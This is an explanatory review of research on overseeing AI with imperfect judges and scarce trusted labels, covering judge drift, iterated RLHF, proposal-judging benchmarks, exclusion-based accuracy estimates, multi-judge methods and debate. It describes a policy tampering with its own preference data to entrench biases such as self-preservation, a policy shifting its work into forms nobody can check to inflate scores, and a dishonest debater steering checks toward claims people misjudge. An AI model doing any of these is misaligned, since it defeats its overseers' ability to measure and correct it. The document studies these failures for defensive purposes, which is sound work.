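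Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained AI judges on mathematics answers from older, weaker models, labelled using an answer key. These judges were 0.9 to 6.2 points less accurate on answers from newer, stronger models. Stronger models' answers may be harder to judge, which could explain part of the drop, but training on the newer answers instead raised accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The old labels were correct, so at least part of the problem was that they covered older models' answers rather than the newer ones being judged.

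In iterated RLHF, developers collect new preferences on the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. By the second formula of Gao and colleagues, covering a fixed distance d in k rounds instead of one raises final quality by v × d × log k, so each additional round helps less. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four rounds with a small policy and simulated preferences on 1,000 prompts per round. Over-optimisation shrank but did not disappear, and for most methods the gains faded after three rounds. Training the reward model on all the old and new preferences together worked best, so old labels remain useful.

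Updating more often can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated both the reward model and a 9-billion-parameter policy after every 64 comparisons, using a larger reward model to simulate the raters. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the policy matched one trained on 200,000 labels collected in advance. Part of this gain came from choosing pairs the reward model was uncertain about and from a change that stopped performance from collapsing late in training. A developer who relies on human experts could use an AI judge for every update and collect a small trusted set at longer intervals to correct the judge.

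### When the policy shapes its own training data

Fresh labels come from the policy's own responses, so the policy influences what the reward model learns. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) show in *Alignment Tampering* how this can reinforce unwanted behaviour. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer prompts containing the phrase "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that did not, with roughly equal probability. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers formed a preference pair for each prompt.

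Only the preferred answer contained the keyword "AI" in 41.21% of the pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%. Human labels on the same kind of data showed a similar pattern, at 36.05% and 1.31%. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time, so it was not favouring the keyword itself. The reward model did not separate the keyword from quality, and scored the version with "AI" higher in 76.9% of pairs with similar content. Reinforcement learning and DPO both raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19.4% to 100%.

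The method worked for nine other biases too, including promoting Tesla, claiming that one gender is superior and seeking self-preservation. Hahm and colleagues tested three kinds of reward model designed to resist over-optimisation. InfoRM is meant to discard irrelevant features, WARM averages the parameters of several reward models, and RRM uses extra data to separate relevant signals from superficial ones. The table shows results for the "AI" keyword under reinforcement learning, with win rates measured against the starting policy.

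| Reward model | Highest share of answers with the keyword | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| WARM | 100% | above 90% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% |
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |

None removed the bias, and the two that limited it also limited the improvement in quality. Four independent reward models (Skywork-Reward, SARM, URM and QRM) preferred answers without the keyword when the content was similar. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses still increased the bias, because the policy's better answers were the ones that contained the keyword.

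The methods that compare cheap and trusted labels would not detect this problem, because an expert would also prefer the better answer in each pair. The two kinds of label would agree, and the residual correction would be close to zero. Labels on pairs that differ only in the keyword would supply the missing information, but someone would have to suspect the keyword before collecting them.

Iterated RLHF eventually helped, because by the fifth round so many of the new pairs had the keyword in both answers that the labels rewarded it much less. The bias then grew slowly, but quality also improved slowly. Hahm and colleagues also propose looking for prompts whose answers fall into two distinct clusters, one with higher rewards, but this test has a false-positive rate of 56%.

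They deliberately trained the policy to link quality with the bias, and left open whether ordinary training creates such links. The link need not be strong. When the biased answers were only slightly better, choosing the best of 16 responses raised their share from 11.0% to 33.2%, but the share did not rise when there was no difference in quality. The policy being trained also need not have the link itself. When two ordinary models were trained with reward models built on the tampered preferences, the share of answers using the keyword rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other.

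## Judging safety research, where trusted labels are few and disputed

Fresh trusted labels keep a correction up to date only if someone can tell good work from bad. This is often hard in AI safety research, which may involve forecasting the risks of AI systems that do not exist yet. If developers hand part of this research to AI, they will need to judge far more proposals than experts can read. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how often AI judges prefer the same proposals as experienced safety researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs of proposals, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

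### How the researchers produced the labels

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing tests miss. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Each researcher spent about half an hour per question, for a combined total of roughly 90 hours.

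The researchers' first judgements hardly agreed. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other discussion pair.

| Preferences included | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
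| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least 2 points apart | 83% |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall. It seems to have helped only in comparisons where researchers felt sure, which were 65 of the 353 after discussion. Fewer than 20 of those also had a two-point gap. Baig and colleagues added pairs of proposals written for different questions to get a usable number, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. Each trusted label is one researcher's preference, and other researchers' scores agree with it an estimated 77% of the time.

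Some of the disagreement came from mistakes that discussion can fix. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about earlier work. But 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views on how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty. No outside record, such as a payroll or an answer key, can settle these. The labels record ten researchers' preferences, which may differ systematically from the truth, as the nurses' diet records may.

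### What a correction could gain

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a new AI system's proposals are better than an old one's. Researchers compare 92 random pairs, and an AI judge compares thousands more. If the true win rate is near 50%, the 92 trusted labels alone give a margin of error of 10.2 points.

If the judge errs equally often in both directions, 60% agreement means a Youden's J of 0.2. With wins evenly split, the correlation ρ between the judge's labels and the trusted ones is also 0.2, so ρ² is 0.04 and the tuned correction reduces the number of trusted labels needed by 4%. The 92 labels then give the same precision as 96 would without correction, and the margin shrinks to 10.0 points. The other corrections would lower precision, to that of 58 uncorrected labels with residual correction and about 4 with the Rogan–Gladen formula. By the same calculation, a second researcher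 who agreed with the first 77% of the time would reduce the number of trusted labels needed by 29%.

Even the 4% saving is uncertain. With 92 pairs, the judge's true agreement rate could be anywhere from 50% to 70%, which implies a saving of between nothing and 16%. The real uncertainty is larger, because some proposals appear in up to ten pairs. Noise in the trusted labels also makes the judge look less accurate than it is, but probably not by much. If two researchers were each right 87% of the time and erred independently, they would agree 77% of the time, and a judge that matched one of them on 60% of pairs would be right on about 64%.

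The judge's errors also depend on the kind of pair. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 matched the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs written for different questions. Its overall agreement was 60%, which implies that it matched them on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs written for the same question. Models appear to favour whichever proposal answers its question more directly, although their instructions included the researchers' guidance not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

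A developer who picks the best of several proposals for one question compares only same-question pairs. A correction learned from the whole benchmark would treat the judge's preference as weak evidence that a proposal is better. On same-question pairs, that preference may be evidence that the proposal is worse, though eighteen pairs are too few to be sure.

General ability is a poor guide to performance on this benchmark. Most of the models Baig and colleagues tested scored at about chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Fable 5 did better with more reasoning, scoring 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. The gap between people and models is also smaller than it looks, because the 77% applies to confident preferences after discussion. The researchers' first judgements agreed with one another about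 as often as Fable 5 agreed with the final labels, or less often.

Another risk is that a reward model trained on these labels could learn ten people's tastes instead of what makes research useful. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of the researchers' verdicts, the models often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

### Trusted labels exist mainly where checking is easy

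AI systems do much better at research when an experiment can settle the result. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts open-ended AI research problems with measurable outcomes, and compared how much computing each needed for its experiments to reach a given score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). *TasteVal* tests designing experiments and the other benchmark tests choosing between proposals, but a developer who had seen only the *TasteVal* result could easily overestimate how well AI judges proposals.

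The same problem affects corrections, because developers can easily collect trusted labels only for tasks whose results they can check. Suppose they can check 60% of an AI system's research tasks. The table gives invented figures for an AI judge that is slightly too lenient on those tasks and much too lenient on the rest.

| | Checkable tasks | Other tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks | 60% | 40% | 100% |
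| True success rate | 70% | 50% | 62% |
| Judge's pass rate | 75% | 80% | 77% |
| Judge's overestimate | 5 points | 30 points | 15 points |
| Estimate after subtracting 5 points | 70% | 75% | 72% |

On the checkable tasks, the trusted labels show that the judge is 5 points too lenient. Subtracting 5 points on all tasks still leaves the overall estimate 10 points too high. Neither reweighting nor more trusted labels on checkable tasks would remove this remaining bias, because the trusted set contains none of the other tasks.

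If the developer assumes nothing about the tasks that nobody can check, the success rate on those tasks could be anything from 0 to 100%. The checkable tasks contribute 0.60 × 70, or 42 percentage points, to the overall rate, and the others contribute between 0 and 40. The true overall rate therefore lies between 42% and 82%, and more verdicts from the judge would not narrow that range.

Training can increase the error in the corrected estimate by changing the mix of tasks. Suppose the policy learns to present more of its work in forms that nobody can check, and the share of such tasks rises from 40% to 70%. If success rates on each kind of task stay the same, the true overall rate falls from 62% to 56%, but the corrected estimate rises from 72% to 73.5%. A developer who relied on the estimate would reward the policy for making more of its work impossible to check.

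To narrow the range, researchers need either a weaker kind of trusted label on the unchecked tasks or an assumption about the judges' errors on those tasks, and they have tried both.

### Experts who can only rule answers out

A specialist can sometimes rule out an answer without knowing the right one. A cardiologist, for example, may be sure that a patient does not have heart disease but not know what the illness is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such exclusions to estimate an AI system's accuracy on multiple-choice questions. For each question, the developer picks one option at random and asks a specialist in that option's field whether it is correct. If the specialist rejects it, the developer checks whether the AI system chose that option.

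The rejected option is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones, so a wrong answer from the AI system matches it with probability 1/(K − 1). If the system chooses the rejected option on a share h of these questions, then

accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × h

With four options and a match on 10% of questions, the accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.10, or 70%. This calculation doesn't require knowing the correct answer to any of the questions.

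Exclusions carry less information than full answers. Yin and colleagues show that matching the precision of one full answer takes 1 + (K − 2)/accuracy exclusions. That is about 4 in the example, but 71 if there are 16 options and the system is right 20% of the time. In one of their tests, a model had to identify a company's industry from Japanese financial reports, with 16 options and accuracy near 20%. The estimate from exclusions alone had a standard deviation of 16 points. Exclusions were more useful when combined with full answers. On a set of medical abstracts, weighting the two estimates by their precision reduced the standard deviation from 0.96 to 0.73 points.

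They also used exclusions to guide an automated search for better agent designs. The resulting agents outperformed hand-written designs on three benchmarks. This suggests that exclusions can serve as a training signal, but part of the gain may come from the search itself, regardless of the signal.

In the accuracy tests, Yin and colleagues generated the exclusions from known answers, so their specialists never made mistakes. If real specialists wrongly rejected the correct answer 10% of the time when it fell in their own field, some of an AI system's right answers would be counted as wrong. In the four-option example, the estimated accuracy would drop from 70% to 64%, and collecting more exclusions would not correct it.

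The method also needs a fixed list of options with exactly one correct answer. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended work fits this form. When software fails, for instance, each engineer may be able to say that the fault is not in their own component. Research proposals are harder to fit, since several may be worth pursuing, or none.

### Several judges with independent errors

Egami and Shin replace trusted labels with at least three imperfect measures, such as the verdicts of different language models. If the measures err independently, they can agree often only if they are often right, so Egami and Shin can estimate their accuracy from how often they agree.

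The simplest case is a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad items, for which J is 2 × accuracy − 1. If two such judges err independently, then

2 × agreement rate − 1 = J of one judge × J of the other

Suppose judges A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The pairwise products of their J values are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two products that involve A and dividing by the third gives the square of A's J: 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. A's J is therefore 0.8, and its accuracy is 90%. The same steps give accuracies of 80% for B and 70% for C. Two judges would not be enough, because there would be only one agreement rate and two unknown accuracies.

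When sensitivity and specificity differ, three judges have six error rates, and the share of good items is a seventh unknown. Their verdicts can form eight patterns of pass and fail, and the shares of those patterns provide seven independent numbers, as many as there are unknowns. The developer must also assume that at least one judge passes good items more often than bad ones. Otherwise, the data would fit equally well with the good and bad labels swapped.

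Egami and Shin then turn each verdict into a corrected value by subtracting the judge's pass rate on bad items and dividing by J, which applies the Rogan–Gladen formula to a single item. They combine the values m₁, m₂ and m₃ from three judges as

m₁m₂ + m₁m₃ + m₂m₃ − 2m₁m₂m₃

This combination reduces the effect of errors in the estimated accuracies. If those errors make each judge's corrected value average 0.9 instead of the correct 1 for good items, the combination averages 0.97. The method gave valid intervals in simulations, and Egami and Shin report that it performed well in a validation study where the judges' errors were only approximately independent.

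The formula can badly overestimate accuracy when judges share errors. Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time but make mostly the same mistakes, so every pair agrees on 90% of items. The formula then estimates each judge's accuracy at 95%. Language models do share errors, as Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found with congressional tweets.

Egami and Shin therefore require judges' errors to be independent only among items with similar recorded features, including numerical summaries of the text. If judges share errors because long proposals are hard to assess, taking length into account can remove the problem. Egami and Shin also recommend using models from different families and varying the prompts. With more than three judges, researchers can use the extra agreement rates to test the independence assumption. However, if every judge treats one kind of flawed proposal exactly as it treats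 good ones, the verdicts will pass the test and the method will count those proposals as good.

Agreement between weak judges is also hard to tell from chance. Two independent judges that are each right 60% of the time agree on 52% of pairs. Measuring that rate to within 2 points, just enough to distinguish it from coin-flipping, takes about 2,400 pairs. AI verdicts on that many proposals are affordable, but at that scale even a slight tendency for the judges to make the same errors would outweigh the real signal.

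### Assumed limits on the judges' errors

A developer who doubts that errors are independent can assume a limit on how often each language-model judge is wrong. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer developed this approach in April 2026. As Egami and Shin describe it, the method combines several judges' verdicts with limits on their error rates from an outside source to calculate a range for the share of items in a category or for a regression coefficient. The method allows any pattern of shared errors among the judges.

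A simple version needs only addition and subtraction. In the earlier example, the judge passes 80% of the tasks that nobody can check. If it is wrong on at most 35% of them, their true success rate is at least 45%, and the overall rate is between 60% and 82%. If a second judge with the same error limit passes 50% of these tasks, their true success rate is also at most 85%, which narrows the overall range to between 60% and 76%. This range includes the true rate of 62% and is less than half as wide as the range with no assumptions.

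The verdicts can also show that a limit on the judges' error rates is too optimistic. Whenever two judges disagree on a pass-or-fail task, one of them is wrong. If one judge passes 80% of the tasks and another passes 50% of the same tasks, they must disagree on at least 30%, so at least one of them is wrong on 15% or more. But agreement does not show that a limit is right, because the judges may be making the same mistakes.

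The range is reliable only if the assumed limits on the judges' error rates are correct. If the developer had assumed that the first judge was wrong on at most 20% of the unchecked tasks, its verdicts alone would have given an overall range of 66 to 82%, which excludes the true figure. This judge is much more reliable on the checkable tasks, where a developer would naturally measure its accuracy, so basing the limit on that measurement would reintroduce the problem the limit was meant to solve. A developer can at least report how the range changes as the limit loosens, as in a sensitivity analysis for survey earnings.

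A range is also hard to use for training. If the ranges of possible success rates for two research strategies overlap, the developer cannot tell from them which strategy to reward. The developer could reward the one with the higher worst case, but this would favour work that is easy to check over work that may matter more.

### Debate with fallible human answers

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question too hard for a person to judge directly. They break their arguments into smaller claims until they reach one that a person can assess. In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute explored debate rules that would still favour honest arguments if a small share of the human answers were wrong. This theoretical work addresses a weakness that an average error rate does not show.

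Suppose the case for a research plan rests on 200 small claims, and people misjudge 1% of such claims. If the rules select one claim at random for a person to check, the person will misjudge it 1% of the time. But a dishonest debater who knows which claims people misjudge, and can steer the debate to one of them, will have at least one to use 87% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. An error rate that is harmless under random checking can therefore let a dishonest debater win most debates if the debater chooses which claim the person checks.

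One way to limit this is to prevent any single answer from deciding the outcome. For example, people could check 100 random claims and reject the plan only if they judge more than five to be false. They would wrongly reject about one claim in a sound plan, so it would almost always pass. In a plan with 10% false claims, they would reject about 11, so it would usually fail. However, a rule that tolerates a few human errors also tolerates a few false claims, and a single false claim can be enough to ruin a plan. Giving crucial claims more weight avoids this problem, but human errors on those claims then do more harm.

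The assumption that people are rarely wrong is also hard to verify without trusted labels, and it may not hold for safety research. Breaking a proposal into small claims could prevent some of the misreadings that Baig and colleagues recorded. It would help less with disagreements about how well a technique will generalise or how future AI systems will behave, because even the smallest claims in those arguments may be forecasts that nobody can check.
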